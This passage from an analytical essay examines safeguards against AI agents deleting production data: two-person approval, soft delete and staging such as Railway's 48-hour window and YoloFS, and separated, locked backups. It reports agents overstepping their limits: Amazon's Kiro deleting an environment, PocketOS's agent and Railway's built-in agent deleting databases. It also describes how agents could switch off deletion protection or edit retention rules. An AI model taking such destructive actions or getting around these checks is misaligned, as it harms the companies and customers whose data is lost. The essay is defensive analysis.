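Both products therefore fail closed. This is clearly right for a deletion, but with AWS's recovery requests, an absent approver prolongs the outage. A company can reduce this risk by naming more approvers than the number of votes required. For example, if any two people in a team of five can approve, requests can still be approved when three are away.

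Permissions must also enforce this separation. Microsoft's *Tutorial* tells customers to make sure the backup administrator doesn't have contributor rights on the Resource Guard. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard in Azure Backup* recommends putting the guard in a different tenant (a separate directory of users and permissions) for maximum protection. AWS advises managing the approval team in a second organisation.

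Azure's design has two weaknesses when the requester is an agent. If the agent uses the administrator's credentials, the guard's owner may be the only person who thinks about the deletion. The owner also grants a role rather than approving a single operation. The administrator needs this role "to be able to perform the protected operations" (Microsoft, *Generally Available*, 2023). An agent with the role could presumably perform a protected operation other than the one the owner had in mind, so the role should expire quickly.

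### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of bad requests, which is about how often Yan's participants did when they judged every action. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. But reviewers tend to miss the same requests. If q is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is:

q² + ρq(1 − q)

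With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 28%.

| Correlation | Bad requests that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

A second reviewer helps much less if both reviewers are inattentive. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands. If two such people had to approve each command and their errors were independent, about 75% of dangerous commands would still be approved.

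Two-person approval can catch fewer bad requests than a single reviewer would if each person relies on the other. Suppose that knowing about a second reviewer raises each person's miss rate from 40% to 60%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 48% of bad requests, compared with 40% for one reviewer working alone. The rule also blocks more legitimate work. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of good requests, nearly 10% fail to get both approvals.

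### Why reviewers miss the same requests

Two reviewers who never confer can still make correlated errors, because some requests are harder to judge than others. If half of all bad requests are obvious and both reviewers catch them, but each reviewer independently misses 80% of the obscure half, then each misses 40% overall. Both miss 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%, twice the 16% expected if their errors were uncorrelated. A request that contains only a volume ID is obscure to almost everyone, so a readable list of what the operation will delete could help more than another approver.

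A shared summary has a similar effect. If the agent writes "removes an unused staging volume" and both approvers rely on that, one false statement misleads them both. It would be better for one approver to start from the provider's records and check which services use the volume.

An engineer who sees that a senior colleague has already approved a request may defer to them and assume they checked it. The approval system can hide the first decision until both people have voted, but it can't stop them from asking the same AI model to explain the request. If the model's explanation is wrong, both may accept the mistake.

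### What hospitals learned from double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify the patient and the dose before one of them gives a high-risk medicine. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2019) reviewed 13 studies of this practice and found insufficient evidence that a double check leads to fewer errors or less harm than a single one. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the check. Patient Safety Solutions notes that ten of the 13 studies were observational, so other differences between wards or nurses could have affected the results.

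*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which researchers found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The rate was 29% lower with double-checking, but they doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered clinically.

A lack of independence may explain some of the disappointing results. Westbrook and colleagues directly observed 298 nurses caring for more than 1,500 paediatric patients, according to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, an article from PCHSS, an Australian health research centre. Many of the checks were "primed", meaning the first nurse gave the second nurse information that could influence the answer. Errors were neither fewer nor less severe with primed checks than with single checks, according to the study's abstract on IVTeam,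 a site about intravenous care.

Nurses also sometimes skip required double checks. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 publications, cites observational studies in which nurses double-checked anywhere from about half of doses to nearly all of them. It attributes missed checks to interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague, among other causes. It also cites earlier findings that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work, and that each nurse may leave the responsibility to the other. Reminders, training and barcode systems improved adherence in some studies, but few researchers have tested these measures well.

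In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices acknowledges that good studies are scarce but defends the judicious use of independent checks. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, found that medication errors were less likely to be harmful where there had been a double check. The audit used existing records, so it can't establish that the double checks reduced the harm.

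Software can solve some of the problems hospitals have with second checks. It can block a deletion until two people have voted, and it can hide each person's vote from the other. Production deletions are also much rarer than doses of medicine, which should leave more time to review each one. But software can't make either person think, or give a junior engineer the confidence to refuse a senior's request. The hospital studies are therefore more useful for predicting how two-person approval goes wrong than for estimating how many bad deletions it would prevent.

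### The outages at Amazon

A second reviewer might well have prevented an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. Rosner-Uddin (2026), in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, reported for the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that shows customers their AWS costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to four people familiar with the matter, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

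Amazon disputes the emphasis on AI. It says that the event was brief and "extremely limited", and that it affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It blames a misconfigured role, which it says any developer tool or manual action could have exposed. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that another event affected AWS "entirely false", but the newspaper quotes an earlier Amazon statement that "both instances" were user error. Amazon also said in that statement that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", so the dispute may be partly about what counts as affecting AWS.

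Amazon's and the employees' accounts are easier to reconcile on approval. Amazon responded to the December outage with "mandatory peer review for production access". If a second approval was already normal, as the employees said, the engineers were evidently able to skip it. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Approving access is also a weaker check than approving an operation, because a colleague who agrees to let an agent into production hasn't necessarily agreed to let it delete the environment.

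Fortune (2026) reported in March that, after several outages on Amazon's retail website, senior vice president Dave Treadwell planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, described a broader 90-day programme for about 335 critical systems that required two people to review each change. According to the same documents, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March, which followed a change that had bypassed the formal approval process.

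Amazon replied that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. Amazon's denial is compatible with the reported two-reviewer rule if that rule applied to all changes to critical systems, with or without AI. It is harder to reconcile with the reported sign-off requirement for AI-assisted changes.

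A senior sign-off would be weaker than two-person approval because it adds only one reviewer besides the engineer who requested the change. Engineers reportedly skipped the usual approval in both the December and 5 March incidents, so these incidents are better evidence for enforcing approvals than for requiring any particular number of approvers.

### Whether a second AI can be the second approver

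An AI model doesn't satisfy NIST's control, which requires two individuals, and nobody can hold a model accountable in the way that CM-5(4) demands. But it could still be a useful extra check. Anthropic gave the same dangerous commands to its 1,053 testers and to Claude Code's automatic checker, and its totals imply the following overlap:

| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---|---|
| Checker let through | 110 | 6 |
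| Checker blocked | 800 | 137 |

If each command had needed approval from both a tester and the checker, 110 of the 1,053 (10.4%) would have run. The testers alone approved 86.4% and the checker alone missed 11.0%, so adding the checker to the testers would have helped far more than adding a tester to the checker. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the testers' and checker's errors overlapped somewhat. Engineers who know which database is live could add much more than these testers did.

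Two copies of the same model would probably add less protection than two people. The copies have the same training, and if they also read the same summary, they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Using a second model from another company may reduce the overlap.

AWS expects that specialised agents might eventually replace some of the fixed rules that limit other agents. For now, a company could let a model block a production deletion but still require two people to approve it. If the model's approval counted as one of the two, one person's mistake could again be enough to let a wrong deletion through.

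### Operations that justify the delay

According to Hembree, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do "a poor job". Hembree also notes that Amazon sells agent services and would benefit if customers dropped human checkpoints. But Brandwine's argument is consistent with Anthropic's measurements, and a second tired reviewer wouldn't help much. Two-person approval should therefore cover only rare operations that can wait and would be very harmful if wrong.

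NIST has an example of such a narrow rule. Its control AU-9(5), which Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces, requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records that the organisation selects. A company that uses agents could reasonably apply the rule to these operations:

- deleting production data that the company can't restore by itself
- deleting backups or shortening how long they last
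- destroying the only key to encrypted data
- deleting the logs that record what agents did
- switching off the two-person rule or changing who can approve

Requiring approval to remove the two-person rule prevents one administrator from removing it and then deleting the data alone. Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* includes removing the protection among the operations that need the guard owner's approval.

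If a company has 12 such requests a year and two people each spend 15 minutes on every one, they spend six hours in total. Waiting for both people may be more annoying than the work, but a company can usually keep an unwanted database for another day. An older version of AC-3(2), reproduced in Tenable's *AC 3(2)*, exempted immediate responses needed for public and environmental safety. The current version replaces this exemption with advice to consider the risk of requiring two approvals in such situations.

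A firm with only one engineer can't follow the two-person rule with its own technical staff. It could pay an outside contractor to be the second approver, if the contractor knows the system well enough to refuse a bad request. As with a single approval, the provider has to enforce the rule in its own API, or an agent can bypass it.

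## Delayed deletion, undo and staged changes

Approvers, even two of them, have to decide before anyone can see what a deletion does. Undo lets people decide afterwards, when the effect is often obvious. An approver at PocketOS on Friday would have seen a volume ID, but by Saturday morning the rental firms could see that their bookings were gone. If PocketOS could have reversed the deletion then, it would have lost part of a day and very little data.

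### The argument against asking first

Interface designers argued for undo long before AI agents existed. Jef Raskin observed that people who have seen the same question a few times click "OK" out of habit, even when they should click "Cancel" (Salon, 2000). Platt, in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, calls confirmation "completely ineffective" and reports never having seen anyone answer "No". He exaggerates slightly, since 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command.

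The best-known version is *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, which Raskin's son Aza wrote for *A List Apart* in 2007. People get so used to clicking "Okay" when they close a document that they do it before thinking about the question. Aza Raskin argues that a louder warning only makes them dismiss it faster. Making them type something doesn't reliably help either. Players of Guild Wars had to type a character's name to delete it, which drew their attention to the typing and away from whether they wanted to delete the character. He recommends dropping the warning and making the action reversible, as Gmail does by offering an undo link after each deletion and keeping the message in the trash.

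Raskin was writing about people who delete their own work and see it disappear. When an agent deletes something, the person who needs to undo it may be asleep. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, nevertheless applied the argument to language models, under the name "post-facto validation". The model acts and a person then checks the result, which they argue is often much easier than checking the code that produces it. They concede that the better check depends on the task. Tasting a cake is probably a better way to judge it than reading its recipe, but for an audit report it may be better to check the process.

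The argument for relying on undo after a deletion holds only if someone notices in time, the effect can be reversed, and the agent can't also destroy the saved copy.

### Railway's 48 hours

The simplest form of undo for a deletion is a soft delete, which marks something as deleted but keeps it restorable for a set period. On Railway it works like this:

1. A person or program asks Railway to delete a volume. Railway freezes the volume but keeps its data.
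2. Railway emails the workspace's administrators a link for restoring it.
3. If an administrator uses the link within 48 hours, Railway cancels the deletion and the volume returns to its original state.
4. Otherwise, Railway erases the data permanently.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended this protection from the dashboard to the API. Abdelwahab writes that the company also delays deleting the volume's backups. The stated principle is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

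Under the new rule, the agent's request would still have taken PocketOS's production database offline on Friday afternoon. But Crane would have had until Sunday afternoon to restore it, with every booking up to the moment it went offline. The rental firms noticed the missing records on Saturday morning, so PocketOS would have had more than a day left to recover them.

Other providers choose different periods. NetApp, a storage company, keeps a deleted volume for at least 12 hours by default, a period that could end overnight. The period should be longer than the longest time the system goes unchecked, which for a small firm may be a holiday weekend.

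### Whether anyone notices

In the reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues studied, most users noticed the harm at once, but 10% of those whose reaction is known noticed only later. A code deletion can be especially hard to notice if the errors the code was causing disappear with it. The loss of archives and old backups is probably even harder to notice, because people may not open them for months.

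Freezing the volume causes an outage, which gets people's attention. System administrators sometimes rely on this effect in a "scream test", where they switch off a server they believe is unused and wait for complaints. A provider could avoid the outage by leaving the volume running until the 48 hours are up, but administrators who missed the email might then not learn of the deletion until the data was permanently gone.

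Several Railway customers have had trouble with the recovery process itself:

- Anonymous (2026), in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, accidentally deleted a development database's volume and tried to reattach it with the command-line tool. The tool reported success, but the volume stayed frozen. Railway's support bot later explained that the emailed link was the right way to restore it. The data was already lost.
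- injung, in *Cannot restore my volume*, tried to restore a volume from the email, and nothing happened. Restoring it from the project's activity feed worked.
- willykleitinho, in *Deleted data*, had stopped using Railway for a few months and remembered two volumes a day after their deletion date. The reply was that they were "gone for good".

These three cases are too few to show how often recovery succeeds, but they suggest that a company should practise restoring a throwaway volume before it relies on the feature.

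The API's reply to a delete request can also mislead an agent. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer complained that the API and the command-line tool both reported a successful deletion, yet the volume was still there. It was in its 48-hour window. An agent that got the same result could easily conclude that the deletion had failed and look for a more forceful method. A better reply would state that the deletion is pending, when it becomes final and how to cancel it.

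### Who can empty the bin

A soft delete gives little protection if an agent can delete something and then empty the bin. Purge protection prevents this by making everyone wait for the full retention period. For example, AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin* states that customers cannot manually delete a resource from the bin. Railway seems to have a similar rule. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a customer asked it to remove a volume immediately, and its support bot answered that the volume was already scheduled for deletion and had to go through the 48-hour waiting period.

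The AWS bin, however, keeps only resources that match a retention rule when they are deleted, and AWS permanently deletes everything else. An agent with permission to edit the rules could remove one and then permanently delete the resources it covered. A company should therefore ensure that no credential that can delete data can also change retention rules. It should also test a new rule before relying on it, because AWS warns that the first rule for a resource type in a region may not take effect immediately.

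Many cloud databases also have a deletion-protection switch, and the provider refuses to delete the database while the switch is on. A switch like this would have stopped PocketOS's agent at its first request, without an outage or any extra storage. But an agent that can change the database's settings can turn the switch off, much as it can supply its own confirmation flag. The switch also usually protects only the database as a whole, so a command that empties every table would still run.

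Versioned storage protects against overwriting as well as deletion, because it keeps the old contents whenever a file changes. Git is the most familiar example, but Zhong and colleagues point out that it tracks only selected files and often excludes sensitive or large ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, so the history needs the same protection as the bin. Some file systems can return a whole disk to an earlier state, but this may also discard unrelated work done since.

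### How YoloFS stages an agent's changes

With staging, changes don't reach the real system until someone commits them. Railway's dashboard, for instance, collects changes to a project's configuration and shows the user a list of differences before deploying them. A Terraform plan is similar, but it predicts the changes, whereas YoloFS, the file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets the agent's commands run and records what they actually do to files:

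1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS puts new and changed files in a separate store and keeps a journal of the changes, including deletions. The original files stay as they were, but the agent sees the disk as if the changes had been made.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the agent sees a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in its journal, so the user can still inspect them.
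4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the overall changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them for later.

YoloFS doesn't let an agent commit or discard its own session. It runs the agent's commands in a separate view of the disk, and its kernel component rejects any attempt to commit from inside that view. Without this restriction, an agent that was confident in a mistaken deletion could make it permanent.

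The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, the agent had to run a lint command, which normally checks code for errors but here deleted source files. In three of the tasks, the harmful program was already compiled, so the agent couldn't simply read its code. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 without YoloFS, let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, although nobody had told it to look for any. After the lint command, it remarked that deleting two files "seems unusual for a linting tool" and restored the earlier snapshot.

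In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. One deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code noticed the deletion but considered it normal. YoloFS still held the change for the user to review, so the original files were safe until someone committed the change. But the test had no human reviewers, and a person might have made the same mistake as the agent. The final commit is also a confirmation, though a better-informed one because the user sees the actual effects instead of a command. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a deleted file would be much harder to spot in a list of 500 changes.

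On 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It averaged 0.4 permission prompts per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. OpenAI's Codex also averaged 0.4 without YoloFS, so staging isn't the only way to reduce prompts. These counts exclude the final review, which also takes time.

YoloFS added little delay. In a test on the source code of Linux, committing more than 100,000 files took an extra 3.5 seconds.

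YoloFS covers only the files on the user's computer, so it would have had no effect on a volume at Railway once the agent's request got through. But it might have prevented the request. Because reading a secret can't be undone, YoloFS by default prompts for permission before a command reads files in the user's home directory outside the project. If PocketOS's token was in such a file, someone could have refused.

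### Checking the result before it becomes final

A program can do part of the review at commit time. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system for cases where an approved database update also does something nobody approved, such as sending a notification. Before allowing a commit, EffectMatch collects the lasting changes the operation makes and compares them with what the application approved. In tests on 206 business tasks, it allowed every correct run and blocked every incorrect commit. Such a check could catch a command that deleted five volumes when someone had approved deleting one. It would not catch an approval for the wrong volume, and it can compare only changes inside the boundary it controls.

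Messages and payments need different treatment because they leave that boundary. *Cordon* (2026), another design for agents, holds them back until the commit and releases them with the rest of the approved work. After that, it offers only an audit record or some form of compensation. However, a reader of A List Apart objected to delaying email for this purpose because people use it for urgent business.

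### Preparing the undo in advance

Staging doesn't suit every live system. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CoAgent* that a production database or a running server cluster often can't be copied for an agent to experiment on, and that the agent may need to see the real effect of one step before choosing the next. In their system, each tool therefore registers a way to reverse a change before making it. For example, if the agent replaces a server's configuration, the system keeps the old one and can restore it.

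Databases have used this approach since the 1980s under the name "saga", and other agent systems have adopted it. *POLAR* describes STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services that keeps a stack of the actions it has carried out, which a separate undo agent can reverse. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) requires a security agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes. The script goes on the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. Irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. The paper's evaluation didn't test whether the scripts work.

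Patil and colleagues' program, GoEX, asks a language model for an action and its reverse, and tests both on a small mock database before touching the real one. For other services, it records whether a reversal worked, so that the model can be "wrong at most once". Even one failed reversal is too many for a production database. GoEX can also hold a database transaction open until the user accepts or cancels it, which guarantees the undo but may keep other users waiting.

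A reversal script for a deletion has to save the data first, because creating a new volume doesn't restore what was on the old one. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, an earlier post on Railway's forum, johanstivenrengifo reported asking Railway's own agent, which is built into the dashboard, to analyse a connection error. According to the post, the agent deleted the database and its disk, set up a new database with an empty disk, and couldn't reverse this because it had made no backup. This is a single user's account with no public reply from Railway, and the user marked it as solved without explaining how. The account is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's later statement that the agent stages all destructive operations for the user to review.

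Other people's later changes can make an undo go wrong in Git, as they can with files and databases. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent make a commit and then tried the documented command for undoing it. When a colleague had added another commit in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest one prevented this. If it wasn't, the history was left unchanged for a person to sort out.

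Few agent systems offer delayed deletion, undo or staged changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory or other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27. That count includes systems that can only revert the agent's own memory, so fewer than 27 can undo a deletion in an outside service.

### What a delay costs

The provider has to store deleted data until the period ends, and somebody has to pay for that storage. Suppose a company's tests create and delete 100 volumes a day, each holding 5 gigabytes. With a 48-hour window, the provider is storing about 1,000 gigabytes of unwanted data at any time. The company could reasonably exempt a volume from the delay if the test run that deletes it also created it.

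Small customers can run into limits as well. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes an anonymous user on Railway's free plan who deleted a service and couldn't deploy a replacement because the old volume still counted towards the plan's allowance. An agent in this position has an incentive to look for a way around the grace period, so it may be better for providers not to count deleted volumes.

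Privacy law limits how long a company can keep deleted data recoverable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires companies to erase personal data "without undue delay" when someone makes a valid request. A 48-hour undo window seems compatible with this, but an undo history with no end date does not. One reader of A List Apart described marking records as deleted and clearing them out "When I feel it's time". A company with a duty to erase data needs to set a fixed date for the final deletion and check that it happened, including for staged copies and old versions of files.

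Delaying permanent deletion does not prevent an outage before someone restores the data. A hospital or a payment company might find that outage unacceptable even if every record is recovered.

A confirmation gate can prevent some of these outages, so it remains useful for production data even with a soft delete. Suppose an approver misses 40% of mistaken deletions, and nobody notices 10% of completed ones until the recovery window has closed. With only the gate, the data would be lost in 40% of cases, and with only the window, in 10%. With both, it would be lost in 4% if the two failures are independent. The gate would also prevent 60% of the outages. Independence is more plausible here than with two approvers, because one person judges a request and the other sees that something is missing. It is least plausible for an obscure volume that the approver doesn't recognise and nobody opens for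 weeks.

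## Backups the agent cannot delete

Railway's window protects a deleted volume for only 48 hours, and it doesn't help if an agent fills the volume with wrong data instead of deleting it. In both cases the company needs a backup, a copy of the data as it was at some earlier time. A separated backup survives the loss of the original, and nobody can delete it with the credentials that can delete the original.

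Several other kinds of copy look like backups but protect against less:

- *A replica* is a second copy of a database that follows every change to the first. It can take over when a server breaks, but it also repeats every deletion, usually within seconds.
- *A snapshot on the same volume* preserves an earlier state of the data, so it can undo an overwritten file. Most snapshots use copy-on-write, which means that the system saves an old piece of data only when something is about to change it. The snapshot and the live data share everything else, and both are lost if the volume is.
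- *A soft-deleted original* is still the only copy. The owner can get it back before the deadline, including any errors that were in it.

### Conditions for a separated backup

A copy is safe from an agent that can delete the original if it meets five conditions:

1. *Another failure domain.* A failure domain is everything that a single event can take down, such as a disk, a data centre or a customer account.
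2. *Other credentials.* No credential within the agent's reach can delete the backup, however broad its scope.
3. *No cascading delete.* Deleting the volume, the project or the account leaves the backup in place.
4. *A retention lock.* The storage refuses to delete or overwrite the copy before a set date, and even an administrator can't bring the date forward.
5. *A tested restore.* Someone has recently rebuilt a working system from such a copy.

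The first condition is hard to judge because systems can depend on each other in ways nobody intended. Railway ran its service across its own machines, Google Cloud and AWS, but still suffered a major outage on 19 May 2026. According to Latent Space's *Railway* (2026), the mechanism for locating customers' programs still depended on Google Cloud.

Many companies follow the 3-2-1 rule, which calls for three copies of the data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different place. The rule protects well against broken disks and fires, but it doesn't cover credentials. A company can follow it exactly and still have one token that can delete all three copies.

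Write-once storage provides the retention lock. Cloud providers implement it in software by giving each file an expiry date. Until then, the API rejects any request to delete the file, whatever token the request carries. Some locks have a weaker mode that administrators with a special permission can override. An agent that finds such an administrator's token could override it too, so only the strict mode meets the fourth condition. However, a company that locks the wrong files for ten years in strict mode has to pay to store them for that long, and may be unable to erase personal data when the law requires it, so it seems wise to start with a lock of a few weeks.

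An isolated vault is a backup store in a separate account with its own administrators, like the AWS vaults described under two-person approval. If the production system sends copies to the vault, it needs a vault credential, which should only permit adding files. If the vault fetches the data with a read-only credential, the production system holds no credential that an agent could use against the vault. Deleting the vault itself early is a good candidate for two-person approval.

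A lock protects existing backups but doesn't ensure that new ones are made. An agent can stop new backups without touching the vault by switching off the backup schedule or changing the password that the backup program uses. The latest copy then gets older every day.

### What PocketOS's provider had kept

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the lost backups were on the deleted volume. Abdelwahab writes only that a cascading delete made them look unavailable, and adds that Railway keeps off-site disaster copies for every customer, including those who have not scheduled backups.

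If Crane is right, the call destroyed the scheduled backups, and Railway must have restored the database from something else, presumably a disaster copy. Railway's new 48-hour delay on deleting backups would then postpone the same loss without moving the backups anywhere safer. If the backups only looked unavailable, their contents survived but PocketOS could no longer find them. In that case, the delay would fix most of the problem, and Railway could have restored the database from either the scheduled backups or a disaster copy.

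Crane couldn't inspect Railway's storage and relied on the warning about wiped volumes still in Railway's documentation. Abdelwahab was better placed to know, but never says outright that the scheduled backups were intact. On either account, one token was enough to take away the live data and every recent backup PocketOS could use, so the scheduled backups failed the second and third conditions.

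The disaster copies were better separated, since the agent's call evidently didn't destroy them all. But PocketOS couldn't count on them when planning for recovery. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether the data was recoverable. Crane wants providers to publish commitments about recovery, which would at least let customers know what to expect.

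Railway's scheduled backups have two other limits that matter if an agent manages the project. First, customers can restore a backup only into the project and environment it came from, so they can't rehearse a restore in staging, and a surviving backup may be useless if the whole project is gone. Second, a restore attaches a new volume and detaches the old one, but backups newer than the restored one stay with the old volume. The old volume would look unused to an agent told to clear out unused volumes, and deleting it could remove the most recent backups.

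### Recovery point and recovery time

The recovery point is the moment a restore returns the data to, and everything recorded after it is missing. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the service working again after the loss. A company usually sets an objective for each, based on the most data and the most time it can tolerate losing.

Suppose a rental platform that takes ten bookings an hour, day and night, loses its database at 4 p.m., and staff need five minutes to re-enter each missing booking from emails and payment records.

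| Backup | Recovery point | Bookings missing | Work to re-enter them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months old | 90 days earlier | 21,600 | 1,800 hours |
| Daily, at 4 a.m. | 12 hours earlier | 120 | 10 hours |
| Continuous, five minutes behind | 5 minutes earlier | about 1 | 5 minutes |

Most of the 21,600 bookings are for rentals that have already ended, so re-entering them can wait. But if customers book two weeks ahead on average, about 240 × 14 = 3,360 bookings are for rentals that haven't started, and the three-month-old backup contains almost none of them. Re-entering those alone would take 280 hours, and some of the customers are arriving the next morning. With the daily backup, one or two employees could re-enter the missing bookings in about a day.

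Restoring an old backup also leaves the company's records inconsistent with those of outside services. PocketOS's newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

Continuous backup copies the database's log of changes as well as the data. To restore, the team loads the last full copy and replays the log up to the moment before the deletion. Replaying the whole log would repeat the deletion, so the team has to know when the harmful command ran. This is a good reason to keep the agent's session log somewhere the agent can't erase it.

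Recovery time depends mainly on the amount of data, the speed of the storage and how long people take to find a usable copy. PocketOS waited most of two days for a restore that took 30 minutes.

### Backups that had stopped working

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, thought it had several ways to recover its database when an engineer deleted it on 31 January 2017. The engineer was repairing a replica and emptied the main database's directory by mistake, then noticed and stopped the command within a second or two. By then about 300 gigabytes had gone. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) goes through what the team found when it looked for a copy:

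- GitLab uploaded a backup to Amazon's storage every day, or thought it did. The storage was empty. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and stopped with an error each time, and the mail system rejected the emails that reported the errors.
- Microsoft's Azure cloud, where GitLab ran its servers, offered disk snapshots. GitLab had not switched them on for the database servers because it trusted its other backups.
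- The replica was already empty, because wiping it was part of the repair.
- A daily snapshot supplied staging with fresh data. This one worked, and an engineer happened to have made an extra snapshot six hours earlier for a test.

GitLab restored the extra snapshot and lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Copying the data took around 18 hours because staging had cheap disks limited to about 60 megabits per second, which is enough to copy about 490 gigabytes in that time. GitLab could have calculated this before the accident, but nobody had planned to restore production from staging.

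The daily upload was in principle the best separated of these copies, since it went to another company's storage. It failed because nobody had tried to restore from it, and GitLab found that nobody had been responsible for testing backups. GitLab then planned to automate restore tests, monitor backups and assign an owner for data durability.

GitLab's alarm relied on an email being delivered when a backup failed, so with a broken mail setting, a failed backup looked the same as a working one. An alarm that goes off when no new backup of a plausible size has appeared for a day avoids this weakness, and would also go off if an agent had switched off the backup schedule. In a proper restore test, a program loads the latest copy into an empty system that has no production credentials, starts the application, checks the date of the newest booking and records how long the whole process took. This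 measures the recovery point and recovery time.

In October 2026, a failed backup also turned the deletion of a Swedish television season into a long delay. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its 22 November premiere. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026), citing Aftonbladet, put the loss at hundreds of days of work.

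The broadcaster, TV4, disputes the agent's role. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, first said that no agent had "acted independently", and blamed human error and a backup that didn't work. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, points out that this didn't rule out AI involvement. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the broadcaster's investigation had found that no AI was involved. Without published evidence for the original claim, the case shouldn't count as an agent incident.

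The backup failed regardless of who deleted the files. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved to 2027. Software companies can make the same mistake if they back up only what is easy to identify. For example, Git can store all the code needed to rebuild PocketOS's application, but not the bookings.

### Two locations under one subscription

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, kept copies of its systems in two places, but both were under the same Google Cloud private cloud subscription. When that subscription was deleted in May 2024, UniSuper lost both copies. In a joint statement with Google Cloud, UniSuper (2024) said that backups with another provider had limited the data loss.

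Backups can survive a deletion like this without being stored with a second cloud provider. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) reports that backups in its own storage service, in the same region as the deleted systems, also survived and were "instrumental" in the recovery, along with third-party backup software. These may be the same backups attributed to the additional provider, if that provider supplied the software and Google the storage. The copies at Google survived because the deletion didn't cascade to them, while the duplicates were lost despite being stored farther away.

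Unlike a separate service, a second provider still protects against losing the whole account. UniSuper's other projects and its main Google account were unaffected, so the incident didn't test this. For PocketOS, even a nightly copy in a separate account with another company would have been a great improvement, provided its credentials weren't in a file the agent could read.

Google's staff left one field blank when they set up UniSuper's private cloud in early 2023, so the system gave it a one-year term and deleted it automatically when the term ended. Google normally notifies customers before it carries out a deletion they have requested, but nobody had requested this one, so no notice went out. A gate that holds delete requests would not have stopped it, for the same reason. An agent that sets up infrastructure could leave a similar field blank, and the loss might come a year after anyone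 had looked at its work.

### The EU's rules for financial firms

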